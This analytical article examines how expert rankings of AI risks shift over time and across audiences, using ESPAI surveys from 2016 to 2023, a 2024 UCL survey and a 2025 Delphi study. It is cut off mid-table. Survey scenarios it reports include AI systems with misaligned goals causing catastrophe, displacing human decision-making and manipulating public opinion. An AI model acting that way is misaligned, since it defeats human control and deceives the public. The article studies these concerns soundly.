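# How much expert rankings of AI risks change over time and between audiences

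## What a ranking of AI risks measures and why it can change

Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause harm in many ways, from filling the news with fakes to ending human life, and the people who build and study it disagree about which of these dangers matter most. Survey teams, journalists and legislators have asked them many times since 2015. The result is usually a risk ranking, which orders AI dangers by how much concern or attention they deserve. People want rankings because money, staff and political attention are limited, and somebody has to decide what comes first. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) give roughly this reason for surveying 272 AI risk specialists in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

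Rankings of AI risks differ from year to year, and at any one time they differ between groups and between audiences. These differences could mean that researchers have learned something, that the question changed, that different people answered it, or that the same people were addressing a different audience.

### The dangers on the list

Six dangers recur in these discussions:

- Misinformation: false or misleading content that AI systems generate or help to spread.
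- Job loss: AI systems take over tasks that people now do for pay, and employment or wages fall.
- Misuse: harm that people cause deliberately with AI, such as cyberattacks, weapons or propaganda.
- Concentration of power: a few firms, governments or individuals control the strongest AI systems and gain an outsized share of wealth and influence.
- Loss of control: harm from AI systems that act against human intentions and that nobody can correct in time.
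- Extinction: AI brings about the death of all humans.

Rankings of AI risks often combine extinction and outcomes that are nearly as bad in a single entry. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016 among researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, includes questions about this broader category. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the wording as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". So when a newspaper reports an expert's "chance of extinction", the expert may have been thinking of a future in which people survive but no longer control what happens.

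The entries overlap and differ in kind. Extinction is an outcome, while misuse and loss of control are possible causes of it. Propaganda could count as misinformation or as misuse; Saeri and colleagues put accidental falsehoods and deliberate campaigns in separate categories. They distinguish "weapons & cyberattacks" from "dangerous capabilities" in a footnote, but concede that an AI-assisted bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Definitions of loss of control also vary. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reserve the term for scenarios where AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", which excludes a chatbot that misbehaves until its developer fixes it.

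Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000) point out in *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* that grouping hazards requires value choices, and that these choices can alter the ranking. Suppose each expert names three top concerns. If the survey team splits misuse into cyberattacks, weapons and propaganda, the votes for misuse are divided among the three, and each ranks lower than misuse would have. A narrow definition can instead raise a problem's rank when the question is where to spend effort. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the example of malaria, which looks more pressing than "global health" because it is an especially promising part of it.

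### Probability, severity, worry and priority

News reports tend to treat "the biggest AI risk" as one quantity. It can be any of four.

Probability is the chance that a stated event happens by a stated date. Both the event and the date matter, because a vague event such as "widespread misinformation" can easily be said to have happened, and a 5% chance over a century is a very different claim from a 5% chance over five years. Of the four quantities, probability can be checked most directly against later events. A superforecaster is a person with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on settled questions. Most AI researchers have no such record, and Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents, though experts in AI research, might lack general forecasting skill.

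Severity is how bad the event would be if it happened. Comparing the severity of unlike harms requires a common unit, and no natural one exists. Saeri and colleagues used five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, where catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. They acknowledge that these harms may not be equally severe. The top level also has no upper limit, so it includes both a disaster that kills two million people and one that kills everybody. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among the five levels, so the average "severity" of a danger already includes probability. This average is a sensible measure, but it is closer to what Bengio and colleagues call risk, the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, than to severity alone.

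In *Worry and Risk Perception*, Sjöberg (1998) treats worry as an emotional reaction and a judgment about the level of risk as an intellectual one, and the two need not go together. Worry also depends on how prominent a danger is in people's minds. *Why Do We Worry When Scientists Say There Is No Risk?* uses the issue-attention cycle, the rise and fall of public interest in a problem, to argue that perceived risk can change while probability and severity stay the same.

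Many AI surveys use the word "concern", which can mean a feeling or a judgment. In ESPAI, respondents said how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Grace and colleagues note that respondents might give a scenario a high rating because it seems disastrous, likely, or both, and that their data cannot separate these reasons.

Priority for policy is the order in which a government or funder should act. It depends on the size of the danger and also on what action can achieve. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with social impact, multiplies three factors:

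good done per extra unit of resources = scale × solvability × neglectedness

Scale is the good that would come from solving the whole problem. Solvability is the share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness is higher when fewer people and dollars already go to the problem, and it counts because people are assumed to take the best opportunities first. A huge danger that nobody knows how to reduce can therefore rank below a moderate one with a cheap remedy. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how tractable each risk is, and they say their prioritization rests on perceived danger, not on costs and benefits.

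Policymakers faced this distinction long before AI. In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency published a ranking of environmental problems by relative risk. According to David Konisky, who has written on the method, the agency meant it as only one of several bases for setting priorities. A careful questionnaire can measure these quantities separately. In *Determinants of Priority for Risk Reduction*, Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther (2000) asked members of the Society for Risk Analysis separate questions about probability, badness, worry and the priority of action.

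Some questions about priority also use a baseline that changes over time. ESPAI respondents say how much society should prioritize AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". If safety research budgets triple between two rounds, a researcher could switch from "more" to "about the same" without changing their view of the danger.

### One expert, four orders

For example, an invented expert, Dr Varga, gives each danger a probability of happening by 2050 and a severity on her own points scale, where extinction scores 1,000. She also rates her worry about each danger from 0 to 10. Then she estimates what share of each danger's expected harm (probability times severity) an extra $100 million would remove. Her estimate is 10% for both misuse and loss of control, where she knows of cheap measures that lack funding. It is 2% for misinformation and 1% for each of the other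 dangers.

| Danger | Probability by 2050 | Severity if it happens | Worry (0–10) | Expected harm removed by $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread misinformation | 90% | 5 | 6 | 0.09 |
| Lasting mass job loss | 50% | 20 | 8 | 0.10 |
| Misuse that kills thousands | 30% | 40 | 7 | 1.20 |
| Concentration of power | 25% | 80 | 3 | 0.20 |
| Loss of control, short of extinction | 15% | 60 | 4 | 0.90 |
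| Extinction | 5% | 1,000 | 5 | 0.50 |

Dr Varga thinks misinformation is the most probable danger from AI and extinction the most severe. She worries most about job loss, perhaps because her former students talk to her about it, but she would spend her money on preventing misuse. Four reporters could interview her on the same afternoon and each accurately quote her on a different "top AI risk".

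Her last column also depends on a value judgment. If she decides that losing all future generations makes extinction worse than 2,400 points, extinction overtakes misuse as her first priority (0.05 × 2,400 × 0.01 = 1.2), even though her probabilities haven't changed. 80,000 Hours assesses scale mainly with future generations in mind, so its reasoning would push her toward scoring extinction higher.

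A change in rank can also be a poor guide to how much an expert's opinion has changed. If Dr Varga doubled her probability of extinction to 10%, extinction would still be the least probable item on her list. But misinformation and job loss are so close in her last column that a trivial revision would swap them.

A group's ranking also depends on how its members' answers are combined. Imagine 100 experts, of whom 90 find misinformation substantially concerning. Forty find extinction extremely concerning, and the other 60 find it less than substantially concerning. Counting everyone with at least substantial concern puts misinformation far ahead. If each expert instead names the single greatest danger, extinction could rank first with 40 votes while the other 60 votes are split among five other risks.

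### Five explanations for a change

Suppose now that the ordering in one year's survey, statement or interview differs from an earlier one, and that both concern the same quantity.

People usually explain a change in rankings as updating, which means that experts changed their beliefs in response to new evidence or arguments. A real update should appear in testimony, interviews and anonymous questionnaires alike, because a person holds the same beliefs in each setting. It should follow something identifiable, such as the release of a much more capable system. It should also last, whereas worry raised by a frightening news story can appear in every setting but fade when the story does. An update should affect some risks more than others. A demonstration that AI can find software flaws, for example, is evidence about cyberattacks but not much evidence about wages. This test can miss real updates,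 because arguments can persuade people too slowly for the change to have a clear date.

An audience effect is a difference between what the same person says to different listeners at about the same time. An expert might lead with cyberattacks before a defence committee on Tuesday and with extinction on a podcast on Thursday. This need not be dishonest, since the committee may have asked about cyberattacks. But someone who read only the podcast transcript from one year and the committee transcript from the next would wrongly conclude that the expert had changed their mind.

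Strategic framing means choosing which risk to stress, or how strongly, for its expected effect on the listener. It can cause an audience effect, but it can also occur without one. For example, a researcher who thinks that talk of extinction sounds eccentric might stress misuse to everybody. Strategic framing should be detectable from its timing, because the emphasis should change when the speaker's incentives do, for instance when they change employer, a bill comes up for a vote or a funder announces new interests. Strategic framing should also be weaker in an anonymous survey, where an individual has less to gain from it.

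A composition effect is a change in a group's average answer that occurs because the group's members have changed, not because anyone has changed their mind. Suppose 70 of 100 researchers put the chance of extinction at 2% and 30 put it at 20%. The mean is 7.4% and the median is 2%. If the next survey reaches 45 people who say 2% and 55 who say 20%, the mean rises to 11.9% and the median to 20%. A panel study removes this effect by asking the same people the same questions more than once.

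A wording effect is a difference in answers caused by how a question is phrased, ordered or scaled. Psychologists usually call this a framing effect, but that name is easily confused with strategic framing, and a wording effect can occur without anyone intending it. The difference should disappear when the wording is held fixed. Researchers can also measure it directly, as Grace and colleagues did, by giving different versions of a question to random subsets of one sample, so that chance alone decides who sees which version.

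| Explanation | What one should see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Updating | The new order appears in every venue after an identifiable event, and lasts | It appears before one audience only, or soon fades |
| Audience effect | The same person gives different orders to different listeners on about the same date | The order is the same for every listener |
| Strategic framing | Emphasis shifts when the speaker's incentives shift | The speaker keeps to an order that costs them something |
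| Composition effect | The change vanishes when the same people answer again | The same people have changed their answers too |
| Wording effect | The change vanishes when the wording is held fixed | The change remains under identical wording |

Several of these can operate at once, and sometimes one can divide the change between them. In the example above the mean rose by 4.5 percentage points. Suppose instead that some individuals had also changed their minds, and that people who answered both times, with identical wording, had moved up by 1 point on average. If they are typical of the whole group, about 3.5 points come from the change in membership. (They may not be typical. People who answer a long questionnaire about AI risk twice could well care more about the subject than people who drop out.)

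Updating and strategic framing are the hardest pair to tell apart, because people often gain new evidence and new incentives together. For example, a researcher who joins an AI company sees unreleased systems and acquires a financial stake at about the same time. If their ranking changes soon afterward, either explanation could be right. Their statements after leaving the company help somewhat, since they may no longer have the stake but still know what they learned. However, they can also have new incentives by then.

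## Repeated surveys of AI researchers since 2016

Since 2016, AI Impacts has used its ESPAI survey to ask similar groups of researchers the same questions every few years. This helps show whether their views of AI risk have changed.

Earlier surveys don't extend the series. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom questioned four groups of experts for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by some point between 2040 and 2050, and respondents put the chance that it would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three. Two of the four groups had attended small specialist conferences, one on the philosophy of AI and one on artificial general intelligence. Any difference between their answers and ESPAI's could easily be due to who was surveyed rather than a change in opinion.

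### Who receives the questionnaire and what it contains

AI Impacts selects experts because they recently published at leading AI venues, not by reputation. In 2016 and 2022 it surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and in 2022 it invited a random half of them. In 2023 it added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). Grace and colleagues found email addresses for 20,066 researchers that year. Of the 18,459 whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) responded. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents and a response rate of 17%.

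In 2023, the team tested whether money would raise the response rate by offering one pilot group $50 or an equivalent donation to charity and a second pilot group nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team then made the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

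AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) repeats almost all the questions from earlier years. To keep the questionnaire short, the team gives most questions to a random subset of respondents, so some comparisons between years include far fewer people than the headline totals. For example, one question about human extinction had 149 answers in 2022 and 1,321 in 2023.

Two questions matter most here. One is about "high-level machine intelligence" (called human-level AI below), which ESPAI defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 30 and 90% within 80. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve through each person's three points, which gives that person's probability F_i(t) that human-level AI is feasible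 by year t. They then average the curves:

F(t) = (F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_n(t)) / n

The forecast year is the one where this average reaches 50%.

In the other question, respondents assume that human-level AI will exist at some point and divide 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". News reports that researchers see "a 5% chance of extinction" are usually based on the median answer for the worst category, or on ESPAI's separate questions about extinction and disempowerment.

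### Results from 2016 to 2023

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Year with a 50% chance of human-level AI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
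| Share wanting society to prioritize AI safety research more | 49% | 68% | 70% |

(Grace and colleagues compare the mean and the 10% threshold for 2022 and 2023. The team first reported the 2022 forecast as 2059, and Grace and colleagues explain that small changes to their code and data cleaning moved it to 2060.)

Researchers' forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive and their attitudes towards it changed at different times. Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date barely changed, but the share of researchers who wanted more safety research rose by 19 percentage points, and the median probability they gave to an extremely good outcome halved. Researchers answered the safety question relative to current effort, which may have grown over those six years, so the real change in attitude could have been larger than 19 points.

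The questionnaire also summarizes a concern of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a highly capable system may carry out a request literally and miss what the person wanted. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 rated this problem as more important and harder than respondents in 2016 had. In 2023, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, but respondents did not generally think working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

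Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the forecast for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier. During that time, OpenAI released ChatGPT and two widely publicized open letters warned about AI. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%.

The 13-year shift in the year with a 50% chance of human-level AI is probably real, but nearer-term forecasts changed much less. ESPAI asks for dates in two formats, one of which reliably produces later answers. Even in that format, the 2023 forecast put human-level AI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022. But the year with a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027, and forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved earlier by one year on average (21 moved earlier and 11 later).

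All of these answers are now more than three years old. Respondents in 2023 thought AI would need about 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, for example, and that estimate has already proved too long.

### Why the median stayed at 5%

The median response shows no sign that researchers became more worried about human-level AI when their forecasts for it moved 13 years earlier, even though an earlier arrival would leave less time to prepare.

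Rounding probably helps explain why the median has changed little. People who think a disaster is unlikely but possible tend to pick a round number, and a median can't move much when many people pick the same one. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave it at least 10%. The median respondent was therefore among the 20% who answered at least 5% but below 10%, most of whom presumably wrote exactly 5%.

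The median would have stayed near 5% even if the answers above and below it had changed quite a lot. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of disaster. If another 3% of respondents had done so, the median would have been 10%. A similar shift appeared within the 2023 survey, in which AI Impacts used three wordings of a question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median was 5% with one wording, where 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 10% with another, where 51% did.

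The median has not been 5% in every survey, however. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), and Grace and colleagues report that the median in that survey for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 2%. The survey used a different team and questionnaire, so it isn't good evidence that the median fell after 2016 and recovered by 2022. It does suggest that AI researchers don't automatically answer 5% when asked about extinction.

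Measures that are less sensitive to rounding fell between 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell by ten percentage points. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, the standard error of that drop is about 2.3 points, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation. The venues added in 2023 don't seem to explain it either, because that year's respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML answered very similarly to the full sample.

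People who gave up partway through the survey could account for some of the drop. Only 73% of respondents finished in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023, and 179 of the 738 people in 2022 are missing from the results of the outcome question. They may have been mostly unworried people who lost patience, but for them to account for all ten points, only about 12 of the 179 (7%) could have given an answer of 10% or more. That seems too low, so dropout probably explains at most part of the drop.

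This makes the puzzle slightly harder, because the typical risk estimate stayed the same or fell while the expected date moved closer. The wording of the outcome question helps explain this, since respondents are to assume that human-level AI will exist "at some point" and judge the long-run outcome, without reference to a date. A researcher who thinks the outcome depends on how hard the technical problem is, and not on when the technology arrives, has no reason to change their answer when their forecast of the date changes.

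A question with a deadline would behave differently. For a disaster that only human-level AI could cause, and that would follow soon after its arrival:

chance of disaster by year t = chance of human-level AI by year t × chance of disaster if it arrives

If a researcher always puts the chance of disaster given human-level AI at 5%, the 2023 forecast of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047 implies a 2.5% chance of disaster by that year. In the 2022 forecast, the chance of human-level AI didn't reach 50% until 2060, so the same researcher's figure for 2047 would have been lower. The estimated risk by 2047 has risen even though the 5% is unchanged, which matters for deciding how urgently to act.

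Beliefs could also offset one another, because an earlier arrival date raises the estimated risk only for people who think speed is dangerous, and researchers disagree about that. In 2023 AI Impacts asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. Five percent chose "much slower" and 30% "somewhat slower", while 23% chose "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster". The remaining 27% preferred the current speed. With 35% favoring slower progress and 39% favoring faster progress, there is no strong reason to expect an earlier date to raise the group's risk estimate.

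A single person could also hold beliefs that offset each other. In 2023, someone might have concluded that human-level AI was closer but that governments, which had started to discuss regulation, were more likely to handle it well. ESPAI can't be used to confirm this, because each wave is a new sample and nobody can track an individual's answers between waves.

There is some evidence that researchers' beliefs about dates and risk are related. Respondents who did their undergraduate degree in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the others, and AI Impacts reports that their median for extinction or disempowerment was also higher. These respondents could differ in many other ways, so the link may have nothing to do with dates. The clumping of answers and the absence of a date in the question seem enough to explain a flat median. Offsetting beliefs are plausible, but the evidence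 for them is indirect.

The forecast year comes from an average of all respondents' curves, so it moves when people at either extreme change their minds. The 5% risk figure is a median, which doesn't depend on how extreme those people's answers are. Comparing the two therefore exaggerates the contrast between changing dates and unchanging risk. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes a later analysis of the same data by Tom Adamczewski, who released his code so that others can try different aggregation methods.

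### Which scenarios researchers found most concerning

ESPAI contains something close to a full risk ranking only in its 2023 wave. AI Impacts asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. These were the top five by the share who answered "substantial" or "extreme":

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
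| AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality by benefiting certain people disproportionately | 71% |

Grace and colleagues also ordered all eleven scenarios from most to least extreme concern. Bias that worsens unjust situations is sixth, and a powerful AI system that causes a catastrophe because its goals are "not set right" is seventh. People spending less time with one another is eighth. Near-full automation that leaves most people economically powerless is ninth (47% had substantial or extreme concern about this), and AI systems with the wrong goals reducing the role of humans in decisions is tenth. Automation that makes it hard to find meaning in life is last. Each scenario was of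 substantial or extreme concern to more than 30% of respondents.

Inequality ranks below dangerous groups with powerful tools by combined share, but above them by extreme concern. The gap is two percentage points, so neither order deserves much weight.

Misinformation's position at the top is more secure, but it doesn't show that respondents thought deepfakes were worse than a loss of control. Deepfakes already existed in 2023, so respondents could be confident about the problem. The loss-of-control scenarios required systems that the group thought had only even odds of being feasible by 2047, late in the thirty-year window. A respondent who expected such systems in 2070 could reasonably report little concern about those scenarios and still consider them the gravest of the eleven listed, which didn't include extinction itself.

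If the loss-of-control scenarios rank low because researchers think powerful AI is far off, those scenarios should rise in the ranking as researchers come to expect it sooner, even if the long-run 5% estimate doesn't change. Testing this would require a second wave with the same eleven scenarios, since ESPAI currently has no trend data for the ranking.

### Whether worried researchers respond more often

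With a response rate of 15%, the survey could be heavily biased. If researchers who fear AI are more likely to respond, the results will overstate how worried the field is.

Several researchers criticized the 2023 survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions, because many took what he called an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had not invited authors from the main conferences on AI ethics. She also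 thought such surveys attract people who have less email to answer or are "keen to have their voices heard", and she took these people to be more junior.

Critics in the article also noted that AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. None of them says outright that worried researchers respond more often, but that could happen if other researchers refused, as Dietterich did, because they disliked the premise.

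Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers this concern at length in AI Impacts' FAQ. She concedes that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, and that some people stay away because of their opinions. Her argument is that both groups are too small to produce the result:

- Of the people who opened the 2023 survey, about 15% left without answering anything. They could see only the first three pages of questions, and only the third page mentions extinction.
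- Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been "a particular interest" of theirs, which should include nearly everyone who works on AI safety.
- Women responded at about 66% of the base rate and expected less extreme outcomes, which is a source of bias, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia responded at 84% of the base rate and gave higher risk estimates, so their absence makes the survey look less worried than it should.

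Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", meaning at most that it had come up in conversation a few times. These people are unlikely to have taken the survey because they feared extinction, yet their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was also 5%.

This is good evidence against the claim that activists created the 5% median, but weaker evidence against the broader charge of bias. So many people choose 5% that two groups with different views can easily have the same median. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher chances of extremely bad outcomes. If such people are overrepresented in the survey, the 9% mean and the 38% share who gave at least a 10% chance are probably somewhat too high.

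The refusers are harder to study because they left no answers. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that opinion might explain about 10% of refusals, though she thinks this is unlikely. Suppose that 10% of non-respondents did refuse because of their opinions, that all of them would have answered below 5%, and that the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. These refusers would then be 8.5% of everyone contacted. The share of researchers giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to 53%, so the median would still be at least 5%. It would drop below 5% only if about 16% of non-respondents were sceptics of this kind, which is possible but higher than the poll's figure.

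Dietterich also doubts that most participants analyze the risk carefully before they give a number, and a perfect response rate wouldn't address that objection. Grace largely agrees that the forecasts are rough, but she defends the survey as evidence of what researchers believe. Such evidence can refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction.

### The 2024 survey and a newer result

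AI Impacts ran ESPAI again in 2024. AlexChalk (2025) asked for more recent data in a forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. They do not appear to have been published by early December 2026. The journal version of the 2023 survey, published in October 2025, covers only the 2022 and 2023 waves in detail, so the latest available ESPAI results are from October 2023.

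Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. The closest ESPAI result is from 2023, when 35% preferred slower progress. The gap of at least 15 points does not necessarily mean that support for a slowdown grew over those three years, because the newer figure comes from a different survey, concerns only frontier AI and includes researchers who favoured stopping development.

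That conclusion would be premature. ESPAI respondents could choose "much slower" but had no option to stop. They chose the speed that would make them most optimistic, which is not quite the same as favouring a policy, and the question told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally. Without this assumption, some people who would like a worldwide slowdown might oppose slowing down for fear that competitors would carry on. ESPAI also asked about AI progress in general, and a researcher could want to halt the largest systems while hoping for faster progress elsewhere.

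The sample could matter even more than the wording. "AI researchers" might mean authors at the six ESPAI venues, employees of AI companies or people who already work on safety, and these groups could give very different answers. The sample and exact question behind the November figure remain unclear, so it can't be added to the ESPAI series as a new data point. The figure is compatible with either a large rise in concern since 2023 or no rise at all. The most direct way to find out would be to ask current authors at the same six venues ESPAI's 2023 question about the pace of progress, with the wording unchanged.

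## How the wording of the question changes the ranking

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% named existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) presents this result as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on "long-term, speculative risks". Yet when ESPAI respondents were asked for a probability eight months before the UCL survey, their median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 5%.

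### The greatest worry and the chance of disaster

Both results can be true of the same people. If 100 researchers each saw a 5% chance that AI ends in catastrophe but worried more about a current problem, such as fake news, their median probability would be 5% and none of them would name existential risk as their greatest worry. A researcher who gives extinction only a 1% chance might still name it, because nothing else would be as bad.

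The higher ESPAI answers are harder to reconcile with the London result. In 2023, 38% of ESPAI respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If the researchers in the London survey held similar views, more than nine in ten of those who saw that much risk must have named some other worry. Someone who sincerely sees a one-in-ten chance of something like extinction would probably mention it. Perhaps they think it is remote, since the ESPAI question has no deadline, or perhaps they chose 10% loosely. The results may also differ because the two teams reached different researchers.

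Wording probably explains much of the contrast, because the contrast also appears within ESPAI, where the sample is the same. When AI Impacts asked how much concern various scenarios deserved, respondents put false information first and a catastrophe from a powerful AI with the wrong goals seventh. Grace and colleagues also asked 671 of the 2023 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A journalist could accurately report from this one survey either that most researchers think fears about AI rest largely on misunderstanding or that most researchers see at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

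Answers in the London survey also depended on the format of the question. When researchers ticked the negative effects that AI could have on people's lives, from a list taken from a survey of the British public, they most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But when they wrote down their one greatest worry, only 4.0% mentioned privacy and 1.1% mentioned training data, while 7.1% mentioned jobs. A list reminds people of dangers they would not have brought up themselves, and ticking an extra box takes almost no effort.

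O'Donovan and colleagues object that ESPAI's method treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that a single probability hides how uncertain and divided they are. This is a reasonable criticism of ESPAI's numbers, but their own question records only each person's top worry, so extinction would score zero even if every researcher ranked it second.

### Two response rates for one survey

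O'Donovan and colleagues give the London survey's response rate as 7.6%, while Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' FAQ, gives 4% and compares it with ESPAI's 15%. Both London figures are correct, but they are based on counts of different people.

The London team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random 99,516 of them.

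| | London survey, 2024 | ESPAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 18,459 |
| Started | 7,595 (7.6%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Finished | 5,318 (5.3%) | 2,650 (14%) |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 (4.3%) | 2,778 (15%) |

(The ESPAI total leaves out addresses that did not work. If some of the London addresses had also lapsed, the true London rates would be slightly higher.)

Grace compares the people the London team analysed with everyone who answered any question in ESPAI. It is fairer to compare the people who finished each survey, which gives 5.3% for the London survey and 14% for ESPAI. The remaining gap is probably partly because AI Impacts paid its respondents and the London team did not.

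She also criticizes the London team for leaving out a fifth of the completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues say they kept only completed surveys from people who had ticked "yes" on the consent form. This is a normal rule, though it excluded 1,058 responses. They accept that people who choose to answer such a survey are unlikely to represent the whole field. A low response rate makes this more likely, but it doesn't show which way the results are skewed. Researchers who are tired of talk about extinction could be as keen to reply as those who fear it.

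### Splitting and merging dangers

The 3% figure also depends on how the London team sorted the answers. They received 3,718 written replies and read them by hand. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into 65 categories, and after discussion the team settled on 51 categories for the full set. An answer could go into as many as three categories, so the published shares add up to about 137%.

With so many categories, each one is small. Existential risk ranks sixteenth, with 3.4% of answers. "Alignment and control", which covers worries about whether AI will follow human values and stay under human control, is a separate category with 4.0%. Many people who work on AI safety would regard these as one worry, since they expect an existential catastrophe to happen through a loss of control. Together, the two categories make up at most 7.4% of answers, which would put them fourth, just ahead of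 jobs at 7.1%.

The joint share for existential risk and alignment could be lower, because some answers may carry both labels. O’Donovan and colleagues do not report that overlap, but they report enough to calculate it for another group of labels. The shares for malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8%, while nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them. If the overlap were proportionally the same for existential risk and alignment, their joint share would be about 6.9%, just behind jobs.

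However, the two worries are so closely related that the overlap could easily be greater. The team reports that 5% of researchers who think artificial general intelligence is inevitable worried about "existential risk/alignment", compared with 1% of those who disagree. If these figures cover both categories together, and undecided researchers fall in between, the joint share would be nearer 4% than 7%.

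Anyone who merges the categories related to loss of control should do the same for the others. In the table below, the lower figure applies if the merged categories overlap as much as possible, and the higher figure applies if they don't overlap at all.

| Merged worry | Categories joined | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious or improper use | Malicious use, misuse | 18–20.5% |
| False or manipulative content | Misinformation, manipulation, low-quality AI content, fraud, difficulty telling AI from human content | 8.8–13.4% |
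| Corporate power and inequality | Power concentration, inequality, profit motive, technology companies | 4.3–13.0% |
| Advanced AI beyond human control | Alignment and control, existential risk, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears, disempowerment | 4.0–12.0% |
| Work | Jobs, deskilling, loss of creativity | 7.1–10.4% |

Harmful use by people stays first under any reasonable grouping, though this row covers more than deliberate harm because the London team's "misuse" category includes incorrect use. Advanced AI could rank anywhere from second place to last place in this table, which the 3% figure alone does not show.

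Survey teams also choose how severe a scenario to describe. Job loss came fourth in the London survey, where people could describe it in their own words. In ESPAI, the two automation scenarios came ninth and last out of eleven, but both described "near-full automation of labor". Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may consider more extreme scenarios less likely. ESPAI had no scenario for researchers who expect AI to put millions of people, but not nearly everyone, out of work.

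### Severity and concern among AI risk specialists

Saeri and colleagues asked their 272 AI risk specialists about both severity and concern, so their study allows a comparison within one panel of experts. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people (79%) completed all of them. The experts considered 24 risks over the five years to 2030. These were the five most severe if companies and governments carry on as they are:

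| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI "race") | 3.49 | 16.6% |
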